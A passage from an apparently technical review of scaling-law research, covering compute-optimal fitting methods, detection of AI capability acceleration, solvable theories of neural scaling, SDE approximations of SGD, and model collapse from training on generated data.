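The estimated waste is much larger for Llama 3. Czech and colleagues read the training results off a graph in Meta's paper and applied Approach 2 to them. They obtained a token exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537 and suggests they read the graph accurately. When they extrapolated to the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the largest Llama 3 model, Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens than an Approach 3 fit to the same points, which would waste 6.5% of the compute budget. The approximation above gives about 7% for an error of that size.

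They estimate the waste at $1.4 million, and refitting to resampled data gives a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. They assume that an H100 chip costs $2 per hour and that training achieves half the chip's peak speed. Their total implies a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second, roughly double an H100's rate for ordinary 16-bit training, so the waste may be closer to $2.8 million. The 6.5% figure does not depend on the assumed peak speed.

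They also simulated the Llama 3 case by generating data from a surface fitted to Llama 3, sampling a narrow range of sizes, and letting the centre drift to three times the best token count. Approach 2 wasted only 0.2% of the budget, or $39,000. By the approximation above, that corresponds to a token error of around 8%.

The simulated mechanisms, at the strength Czech and colleagues chose, thus account for about a thirtieth of the waste they estimate from the real data. The lopsidedness of the curve can explain little of the rest, because the fitted Llama 3 exponents are almost equal (β is 0.97 times α). Czech and colleagues conclude that the real experiment had worse sampling problems than their simulation. Noise is another possible cause, since the simulated data appear to have none. Real losses may also depart from the formula, which would make the two approaches disagree even with well-placed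 samples.

A filtering experiment supports the first two explanations. Czech and colleagues removed points that lay too far to one side of a curve's minimum, and dropped whole budgets whose curves had no statistically detectable curvature. The two approaches then gave almost the same answer for Llama 3. No method can find a clear minimum in a curve with no detectable curvature, so part of the 60% is probably noise and not a flaw in the parabola. On the original Chinchilla data, the same filters reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still a substantial disagreement.

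Approach 2 may waste more of the budget for models that handle more than text, since their exponents, α and β, tend to differ more. In simulations based on published surfaces, it wasted 8.0% for a model of audio and text, and 10.1% for a model of several media whose β was nearly twice its α.

### The reference answer is also a fit

In the simulations, Czech and colleagues know the best token count because they chose the loss surface. For Llama 3, their reference is the Approach 3 fit, extrapolated to a scale where nobody has trained the alternatives. The 60% figure is therefore the difference between two extrapolations, and it is an error in Approach 2 only if Approach 3 is right.

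Approach 3 has failed before. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the Chinchilla paper's plots and found that the published Approach 3 formula fitted the data badly. The fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, and the Chinchilla team had rounded the parameters enough to bias the predictions. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. A corrected fit agreed with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods.

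Epoch AI acknowledges in its article on *Chinchilla Scaling* that its researchers had already used the faulty values to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

Czech and colleagues use the same rounded values for their Chinchilla surface. The rounding doesn't affect tests of parameter recovery, which can use any surface, but it means the 5.1% shortfall may not apply to the real Chinchilla runs. When they refitted the formula to the runs below 10^21 FLOP, they got α = 0.351 and β = 0.459. Because β is the larger exponent in this fit, the parabola would overestimate the optimal number of tokens instead of underestimating it.

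They attribute the numerical difficulty of Approach 3 to the lopsided error surface. Near the best fit, changing *A* or *B* slightly barely affects the fitting error, while changing α or β affects it strongly. The ratio between the steepest and flattest directions is about 350 billion, so a program can easily stop before reaching the best fit. Their alternative, VPNLS, searches only over α and β. Once those are fixed, the formula is linear in *E*, *A* and *B*, so ordinary least squares can solve for these three directly. This reduces the ratio to about 11. On noise-free data, VPNLS recovered all five parameters almost exactly. Standard Approach 3 also did well, with slightly larger errors.

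They then added random noise to the lopsided, drifting case and fitted 9,216 made-up datasets with each method. The worst error in the exponent for parameters, whose true value is 0.25, was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for Approach 3 as the Chinchilla paper specifies it, and 34% for VPNLS. When Approach 3 started from a single random guess, its worst error was 296%.

The 716% figure exaggerates the practical danger. The fit missed an exponent of 0.25 by about 1.8, and any researcher would throw out such a result. The noise was also unrealistically strong, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2, whereas Czech and colleagues use 0.01 to 0.05 when they match the noise to real experiments. In that more realistic test, on a symmetric surface with well-centred samples, Approach 2 had no bias, but its estimates had about eight times the variance of those from Approach 3. This is stronger evidence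 against Approach 2 than the 716% figure, because the test conditions favoured it.

Approach 3 has an advantage in all these tests because it fits the same formula that generated the data. Good recovery shows that the program can find the right parameters when the formula is true. Czech and colleagues say they assume the formula is correct, and they note that researchers have proposed other formulas.

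Real data can leave the parameters ambiguous even if the formula is true. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied Approach 3 to four published sets of training runs, including Llama 3's. For each set, they searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as the standard result. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

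Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation doesn't always remove the ambiguity. On one made-up dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error that still differed by a factor of 75.

This ambiguity concerns the predicted loss, but the best split between parameters and tokens may be much better determined. *E*, for instance, strongly affects how low the loss can go but does not appear in the condition for the best split. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how the Chinchilla results respond to perturbations and concluded that the advice on the split is robust. A developer can therefore trust a scaling law more for dividing a budget than for predicting what the budget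 will achieve, which is the use that forecasts of AI capabilities depend on.

### Detecting an acceleration in AI progress

Forecasters who want to know whether AI progress is speeding up can test their methods on made-up data too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

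σ(*s*(*c* − *d*))

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, *s* determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon this method would detect an acceleration by inventing a history in which capabilities rise steadily and then suddenly start rising twice as fast. They added random noise, generated benchmark scores, and used only those scores to estimate the capabilities. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the leading models, with the point where the lines meet determined by the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set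 ratio.

With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. But when Ho and colleagues generated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

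These false alarms make a detection weak evidence of acceleration. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly affected how quickly the method detected it. False alarms may also explain this result, because if many of the early detections were due to noise, they would have occurred whatever the size. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

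On the real benchmark data, the method estimated a break in April 2024, with capabilities rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. This small shortfall is not evidence against a doubling, because a true doubling would produce a ratio below 2 about half the time if the estimate errs equally often in each direction. The ratio is also not strong evidence of an acceleration. If the simulations used the same threshold, at least one in seven simulated histories without any acceleration produced a ratio above 2, even under the most favourable conditions.

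The simulated scores also follow the method's own formula, which gives each model a single capability value. Real models' abilities are more uneven. For example, Anthropic's Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on a benchmark of software problems, and several score lower than it predicts on one that involves images. A shift in what developers train their models to do could therefore look like a general acceleration, and the false-alarm rates do not account for this.

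Ho and colleagues cite METR's time horizons as supporting evidence. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given probability. The doubling time of these horizons may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 1.75-fold speed-up. METR's tasks differ from most of the benchmarks, so the agreement provides some support. But the two series include many of the same models, and a burst of progress confined to software work could have raised both.

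## Solvable theories of learning compared with trained networks

Researchers fit the exponents of a scaling law to their training runs, so the fit can't explain why loss follows a power law or when it will stop doing so. Theorists try to explain both by deriving the law from a model of training simple enough to solve. They can then compare the derived law with trained networks, which do not share the model's assumptions.

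### How theorists make training solvable

A neural network passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the layers interact, nobody can solve the resulting equations in general.

Theorists often replace a neural network with a linear model on random features. A feature is a number computed from the input. A real network learns its features, but in this model they are fixed random functions, and training adjusts only how much each one contributes to the output. With squared error as the loss, training becomes linear regression, which theorists also use to study models that learn from their own outputs.

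A very wide network can behave much like this. If its initial weights have a suitable scale, training changes each weight so little that a linear approximation around the starting point stays accurate. The features are then the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and their inner products between pairs of data points form the neural tangent kernel. Theorists call this regime "lazy" and contrast it with feature learning, in which the features change during training.

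A second simplification replaces the data with Gaussian noise that has the same correlations. The theory then depends on the data only through the covariance matrix. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns, or modes, that vary independently, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly each mode varies.

Theorists also replace the separate steps of gradient descent with a continuous equation, so the weights move along a smooth path. If each gradient comes from a random sample of the data, the equation includes a noise term.

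### The loss, one mode at a time

In the simplest version, the model learns each mode independently of the others. Suppose mode *k* has strength *k*^−(1+*a*), and the model starts with an error of 1 in its weight for every mode. Gradient descent shrinks each error at a rate equal to the mode's strength. The loss adds up the squared errors, weighted by strength, so after time *t* it is

*L*(*t*) = Σ *k*^−(1+*a*) exp(−2*t* *k*^−(1+*a*))

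The model has mostly learned a mode once *t* times its strength exceeds about 1, which is true of the modes up to *k*\* = *t*^(1/(1+*a*)). Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the modes beyond *k*\*. Their strengths add up to about *k*\*^(−*a*)/*a*, and so

*L*(*t*) ∝ *t*^(−*a*/(1+*a*))

With *a* = 1 the loss falls as 1/√*t*, so halving the loss requires training for four times as long. The error in each mode decays exponentially, and the power law comes from how strength is spread over the modes.

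The loss follows a power law only as long as the data does. The table gives the loss with *a* = 1 in three cases: a task with infinitely many modes, a task with 1,000 modes, and a task with infinitely many modes for a model that can represent only the first 1,000.

| Training time *t* | Endless modes | Task has 1,000 modes | Model has 1,000 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0627 | 0.0617 | 0.0627 |
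| 10,000 | 0.00627 | 0.00527 | 0.00627 |
| 250,000 | 0.00125 | 0.00040 | 0.00140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00063 | 0.00003 | 0.00103 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.00031 | 0.00000002 | 0.00100 |

Mode 1,000 has a strength of one millionth, so the model learns it around *t* = 10^6. If the task has no more modes, the loss then falls about 1,400-fold between the last two rows instead of halving. If the task has more modes but the model can't represent them, the loss levels off at 0.001.

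At *t* = 10,000, the limited model's loss is still within about 0.1% of the loss with infinitely many modes. A power law fitted up to that point would give no sign of the plateau.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, find a similar limit for data and parameters. In their theory, the power law holds only while the number of underlying dimensions in the data is much larger than both the size of the training set and the number of parameters. They noted that experiments with language models had not yet shown what happens beyond that limit, and that nobody had measured where it lies for natural text or images.

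### Testing theories of scaling laws

Maloney and colleagues draw Gaussian data whose eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1 + α, map them to *N* random features, and fit a linear regression to *T* examples. With the best amount of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that prevents overfitting, the loss closely follows

*L* = *L*₀ (1/*N* + 1/*T*)^α

where *L*₀ is a constant. The smaller of the two resources dominates. With α = 1, 1,000 features and 10,000 examples, ten times as much data would lower the loss by only 8%, so a developer should increase both together.

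They checked one part of this theory on real data. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the eigenvalues followed an approximate power law from about the tenth onwards. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the raw data has at most that many modes. Passing the images through random nonlinear features extended the power law further, while random linear features did not. This may help explain how a network keeps improving when its training set is much larger than the number of values in each input.

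However, Maloney and colleagues compared the loss formula only with simulations of their own model. They also solved the regression exactly instead of training the model step by step, so their theory can't predict the best way to allocate a fixed amount of compute.

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) includes training time. In its model, the *k*-th mode's contribution to the loss falls as *k*^(−*p*), and the rate at which it is learned falls as *k*^(−*q*). The basic case above has *p* = *q* = 1 + *a*. Except on very easy tasks, the loss falls as *t*^(−(*p*−1)/*q*) when training time *t* is the bottleneck and as *N*^(−(*p*−1)) when model size *N* is.

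If compute *C* is proportional to *Nt*, the best plan is to stop when the number of modes learned, *t*^(1/*q*), matches the number the model can represent, which is proportional to *N*. This gives

*N* ∝ *C*^(1/(1+*q*)), *t* ∝ *C*^(*q*/(1+*q*)) and *L* ∝ *C*^(−(*p*−1)/(1+*q*))

For *q* = 2, a model given ten times the compute should be 2.2 times as large and train for 4.6 times as long. Bordelon and colleagues point out that the published Chinchilla exponents also slightly favour training time. This supports the prediction only weakly, because Czech and colleagues' refit to part of the Chinchilla data favours model size.

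They then tested the theory on a Wide ResNet, a standard type of image network. Its task was to tell living things from objects in CIFAR-5M, a dataset of several million small images. They measured both exponents from the network's tangent kernel before any training. The eigenvalues fell as *k*^−2.0, and the share of the task that the first *k* modes left unexplained fell as *k*^−0.15. The theory predicts that the loss falls as *C*^(−0.15/3), or *C*^−0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

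When Bordelon and colleagues trained linearised versions of the network, the losses agreed closely with this prediction. The test was demanding because they hadn't fitted the exponents to the training curves. But when they trained the same architecture normally, the loss fell considerably faster, with a different exponent, and the kernel kept changing throughout training. The theory was accurate for lazy networks but underestimated how fast the loss would fall in a network that learned features.

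Maloney and colleagues suggested that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. The ResNet result is compatible with this, since the lazy networks also followed a power law. But feature learning changed the exponent, which forecasters need to know.

Some qualitative predictions of the theory match ordinary networks better. For example, it implies that training several small models and averaging their outputs uses compute less effectively than training one larger model. Averaging removes the random differences between the small models, but they all miss the weaker modes. Bordelon and colleagues cite experiments on real networks that also found limited benefits from averaging.

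*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* solves a similar model that sees each example only once. Its loss has terms for training time and model size, plus one for noise from random batches of data and one for distortion by the random features. Different terms dominate depending on the data and the task, which gives seven regions with different behaviour. Earlier analyses with only the first two terms agree with the full solution in just one of these regions.

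At one point on the border between two regions, the theory predicts that the lowest achievable loss falls as *C*^−0.643. Simulated training of models with 200 to 12,800 parameters gave an exponent of −0.648. In another region, the exponents would have matched the theory only with more parameters than the researchers could simulate. Some measured exponents were still changing even with a full day's computation on an A100 chip.

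Later theories are closer to how language models work. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) studies feature learning, which the lazy theory leaves out. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies models that perform regression on examples in their input. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch, 2026) studies a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. Such a model can capture the uneven frequencies of words, but nothing that depends on longer passages.

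### Gradient descent as a continuous equation

In practice, developers estimate each gradient from a small random batch of training data, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One step changes the weights *x* to *x* − η*g*, where *g* is the noisy gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Many theorists replace this with a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

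d*X* = −∇*L*(*X*) d*t* + (ηΣ(*X*))^(1/2) d*W*

∇*L* is the gradient over all the data, Σ is the covariance of the noise in *g*, and *W* is a continuous random walk. The equation replaces the real noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

Making the batch κ times as large divides Σ by κ, so multiplying η by κ as well leaves the equation unchanged. Developers use this "linear scaling rule" to train with larger batches, and hence on more chips at once, without retuning the learning rate.

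*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) provides the mathematical basis for modeling stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a stochastic differential equation. For a small model, it compares the equation's exact solution with the average of a million runs of SGD. But the proof that the equation stays close to SGD requires a very small learning rate, as Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. The proof doesn't specify how small, and practical training uses large rates because the resulting networks do better on new data.

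Simulating the equation directly would mean computing the full gradient and the noise covariance at a long series of tiny time steps. Li and colleagues devised a cheaper method, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG). For a chosen whole number *l*, each step draws two independent batches, combines their gradients with weights

(1 + √(2*l* − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2*l* − 1))/2

and uses a learning rate of η/*l*. With *l* = 5 the weights are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same, while their squares add up to 5, so the noise variance is five times as large. Five of these small steps then have about the same average movement and the same amount of noise as one step of SGD. At *l* = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as *l* grows it approaches the SDE. If accuracy stays the same as *l* increases, the SDE is a good description of training, at least as far as accuracy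 is concerned.

Li and colleagues trained two families of image networks, PreResNet and VGG, with *l* between 1 and 32. With batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves on CIFAR-10 nearly coincided, whichever normalisation layers the networks used. With batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, set by the scaling rule, SVAG converged to a different accuracy curve from SGD's.

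The SDE also failed with batches of 128 on CIFAR-100, which has more image categories, when the networks used group normalisation. Accuracy in these networks improved as *l* grew, so the SDE would have overestimated SGD's accuracy.

A separate experiment tested the assumption of Gaussian noise by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance as SGD's noise to the full gradient. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for the full gradient with no noise. For this network, accuracy depended heavily on the amount and direction of the noise but hardly at all on its exact distribution.

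The failure with large batches has a geometric explanation. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the weights, and by Pythagoras's theorem each step increases the squared length of the weight vector by η²|*g*|². On average |*g*|² is *G* + *V*, where *G* is the squared size of the true gradient and *V* is the variance of the noise. In the continuous equation only *V* lengthens the weights, because a smooth movement at right angles leaves their length unchanged.

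Leaving out *G* does little harm when the noise is much larger than the gradient. But a larger batch reduces *V*, so the omission matters once the batch is large enough. Longer weights make each later step a smaller relative change, so the error also affects how fast the network learns.

Li and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only one training run. They predict that the linear scaling rule will fail if the batch grows by more than a factor of 2(1 + *V*/*G*). If the noise variance *V* is five times the squared gradient *G* at a batch size of 128, the limit is 12 times that size, or 1,536. In their experiments, test error began to rise close to the predicted sizes. They chose the factor of 2 after finding that it worked well across their experiments, so the agreement is partly a result of tuning.

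Theorists still use the equation without such a test. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) ignores the finite step size for simplicity, on the grounds that the equation is a good approximation when the learning rate is small. The ratio of noise to gradient would help show whether the approximation is accurate for a given network.

Developers usually train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight and therefore require a different equation. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) is one of several attempts to derive it. Other researchers have adapted SVAG to adaptive methods and found some evidence that the corresponding equations track training in realistic networks.

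### Using the same weights forwards and backwards

To compute a gradient, a program first runs the network forwards, and a layer with weight matrix *W* turns its input *x* into *h* = *Wx*. The program then works backwards from the loss, multiplying by the transpose of *W* at the same layer. Theorists who study networks with random initial weights often treat the matrix in the backward pass as if it were drawn independently of *W*. This "gradient independence assumption" lets them replace the average of a product with a product of averages.

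The assumption is false, since the forward and backward passes use the same weights, but it still works surprisingly often. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), which adopts it from earlier work by Yang and Schoenholz and others, reports excellent agreement between its calculations and simulated networks. In *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), Greg Yang proved that the assumption gives correct results for very wide networks with standard architectures, provided they don't use batch normalisation.

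*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a simple condition under which the assumption is safe. The output layer's weights must be random with mean zero, independent of all other weights, and not used anywhere else in the network. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives another proof that this condition is sufficient. Yang shows that the assumption can give wrong answers when the condition fails.

A small network shows how this can happen. Let *x* be a list of *n* ones, let *W* be an *n* × *n* matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/*n*, and let the output be the sum of the squares of *h* = *Wx*. The gradient with respect to *x* is 2*W*ᵀ*Wx*. The average of *W*ᵀ*W* is the identity matrix, so every entry of the gradient averages 2. If the theorist replaces *W*ᵀ with an independent copy, the average becomes zero, and the theorist would conclude that the output doesn't respond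 to the input on average.

This network breaks Yang's condition because it sums the squares with fixed weights of 1. If each square instead had a random weight with mean zero, positive and negative contributions would cancel, and the average gradient would be zero with or without the assumption.

Real networks have a finite width. For networks that use the ReLU, a common nonlinearity, *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) proves that the assumption doesn't change the average ratio between the squared sizes of the gradient at two layers. The proof doesn't establish how much individual networks vary around that average.

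All these results apply to random weights, before training. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. Theories of lazy networks can still rely on the assumption of random weights because training hardly changes them, but the ResNet experiment shows how far ordinary training can depart from lazy training.

### Extrapolating to the largest models

Success in small networks is stronger evidence for some of these assumptions at frontier scale than for others. The proofs about gradient independence concern the limit of infinite width, so the assumption should become more accurate as networks get wider. If it works in a small network that meets Yang's condition, there is good reason to expect it to work in a large one at the start of training.

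The SDE's accuracy, by contrast, depends on the batch size, and developers use large batches to keep thousands of chips busy. Its success with batches of 128 small images is therefore weak evidence about such runs. Measuring the gradient and the noise during a large run would give a developer better evidence than any small experiment. Even then, the condition derived by Li and colleagues might not apply, because it assumes plain SGD and training that has reached a steady state, which a single pass through a body of text may never do.

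Exponents are the hardest results to extrapolate, because a small error in an exponent matters more as compute grows. *4+3 Phases* suggests that a model with more than 1,000 parameters is large enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is tolerable. An A100 running at peak speed for a day performs about 2.7 × 10^19 operations, and training the largest Llama 3 model took roughly 1.4 million times as many. Over that range, an error of 0.05 changes the predicted loss by a factor of two. The linearised ResNet's exponent was itself 0.05, so an error of that size could mean that its loss doesn't fall at all.

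Solvable theories give forecasters a plausible reason to expect power laws, and identify measurable causes that would end them. To estimate the exponent, forecasters still need training runs in which the network learns features, at sizes as close as possible to the one they want to predict.

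## Training on the outputs of earlier models: equations, simulations and experiments

Scaling laws, and the theories that try to explain them, treat training data as draws from one unchanging source. This is becoming less true of web text, because people publish what AI systems write and developers then train new systems partly on that output. Errors could build up as this cycle repeats. Researchers call a serious decline in models from this cause "model collapse", though they disagree about what counts as collapse.

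Nobody can yet observe ten generations of frontier models, each trained on the outputs of earlier ones, so the predictions rest on equations, simulations and experiments with small networks.

### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

The simplest version replaces the AI model with a Gaussian distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. A researcher fits the distribution to *M* real numbers, draws *M* new numbers from it, fits a second distribution to the new numbers alone, and so on. The variance represents the diversity of the outputs.

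The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average only 1 − 1/*M* times the true variance. This factor multiplies over the generations, so with *M* = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* makes the variance estimate right on average, so the expected variance never changes, but a typical run still collapses. With 100 samples, the estimate is typically off by about 14%, and a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves only 98% of the starting value. The typical run therefore loses about 1% of its variance per generation, and after 100 generations the median variance is 36% of the original. About a quarter of runs end with more variance than they started with,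 some with far more, which keeps the mean at 100% of the original.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 chains with 100 samples per generation, a starting variance of 1 and a known mean. The simple estimate of the variance is unbiased when the mean is known, so the expected variance stays at 1. But after 100 generations the variance had fallen below 0.05 in roughly 10% of the chains, and after 500 in more than 70%. Meanwhile, the average squared error of the variance had risen above 12,000.

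Most of that average came from a single chain, whose variance exceeded 10,000. The square of that variance, divided by the 10,000 chains, adds at least 10,000 to the average. The exact formula for the average after *n* generations, (1 + 2/*M*)^*n* − 1, gives about 20,000, so even 10,000 chains are too few to estimate it well. Xu and colleagues argue that collapse should be judged by the probability of a bad outcome, because a developer goes through the loop only once.

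The same arithmetic limits what the example can show about language models. The decline takes about *M* generations, so with a million samples it would take about a million generations, and developers train on trillions of tokens. Rare items can disappear much sooner. An item that appears on average once in *M* samples has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation's data, however large *M* is, and in this model, once lost, it can never return.

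### Replacing the data or adding to it

The Gaussian loop discards all the old data at every step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep that data. It uses linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. The first model learns *d* weights from *T* real examples. Each model then labels the same inputs again, with fresh random noise of variance σ², to produce the next batch.

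Let *e*ₙ be the error that the noise in batch *n* adds to the fitted weights. Its average squared size is

*v* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

If each batch replaces the last, the weights in generation *n* are those of generation *n* − 1 plus the error *e*ₙ. The errors are independent, so their average squares add up to *nv* after *n* generations.

If the batches accumulate, the fitted weights are the average of the fits to the separate batches, because every batch has the same inputs. The average over the first *n* − 1 batches is simply the previous model. The new batch comes from that model, so its own fit equals the previous weights plus *e*ₙ. It makes up only 1/*n* of the data and therefore moves the weights by *e*ₙ/*n*. The total squared error is

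*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times *v*.

The table gives the error as a multiple of *v*. It includes an intermediate rule, in which generation *n* learns from *n* batches all generated by the latest model, and a comparison with *n* batches of real data.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
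| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Simulated regressions matched the formulas for the synthetic data almost perfectly, which verifies the algebra. The bound assumes that the noise is independent and averages zero, that every generation adds the same number of examples, and that nobody filters them.

The assumption about the noise matters most. Suppose every synthetic batch also contains the same systematic error *b*, perhaps because the model can't represent some feature of the data. Under accumulation, batch *n* then moves the weights by a further *b*/*n*. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so the accumulated error never stops growing. It is 1.9*b* in generation 10 and 4.2*b* in generation 100, much less than the 9*b* and 99*b* under replacement.

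The systematic error grows faster if the volume of synthetic data grows faster. If each generation adds twice as much data as all the previous ones combined, the newest batch always makes up two thirds of the total, and the systematic error increases by 2*b*/3 each generation. This may explain why results deteriorated in an early image experiment by Martínez and colleagues, even though data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues observe that collapse seems to have occurred there only when each generation added twice the accumulated total.

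### Tests with trained networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained series of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. After each generation, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size. A GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters began with a loss of 1.82 on held-out stories. With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, while with accumulation it was 1.74 by the fourth. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. It rose from 6.2 to 18.4 over the ten generations of replacement.

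Larger models showed the same pattern. One with 126 million parameters went from 1.71 to 2.23 with replacement and to 1.59 with accumulation. The 9-million-parameter model, when trained on a growing set of purely synthetic stories, reached 2.18 in the fourth generation, between its results under the other two rules, as the regression predicts.

The regression ranked replacement and accumulation correctly but got the amounts wrong. With replacement, the loss rose by 0.19 per generation up to the fourth and by less than half that afterwards, whereas the formula predicts a steady increase. With accumulation, the loss fell, although the formula predicts that the error will rise by up to 64%.

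Longer training probably explains the fall in loss. Each model made one pass over its data, so a fourth-generation model trained on four times as much text as the first. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the stories, the loss fell from 2.56 to 2.28 with accumulation. A model trained for three passes on the original stories, with no synthetic text, reached 1.99, so in this comparison repeating the real data helped more than adding three synthetic batches.

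The "real" stories were also synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them at a kindergarten reading level, and the stories contain little of the rare material that people fear models will lose.

The results for images were less favourable to the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities' faces. The generated faces became less varied under replacement until they all looked alike. The error still kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces. Accumulation kept the loss roughly constant over eight generations for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules.

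### The collapse experiment in *Nature*

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) popularized the claim that AI models will collapse. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

Their main theorem is that, in the Gaussian loop with a fixed sample size and full replacement, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed the statement of the replacement assumption, in which the new model's outputs were originally excluded instead of the older data.) Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the growth in distance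 to the mean, which drifts from its starting point, while the shrinking variance adds only a limited amount.

For the language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model Meta had already trained, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles, had it write the next 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next generation on its output. After nine rounds, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

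The average scores deteriorated less. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the paper, report that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

The regression model helps explain why 10% real data can be enough. If a fraction *g* of each generation's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, each step multiplies the inherited error by 1 − *g* before adding new noise. The squared error then levels off at *v*/(1 − (1 − *g*)²), which is 5.3*v* for *g* = 10% and about 50*v* for *g* = 1%. A systematic error also levels off, at 9*b* for *g* = 10%.

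How the models generated text probably contributed to the decline. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, and so tends to leave out unusual text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which also favours likely words, raised the loss after ten generations of replacement from 2.91 to 9.85. But repetition alone doesn't account for the collapse, because penalising repeated phrases made the models in the *Nature* experiment worse.

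### How much harm a small share does

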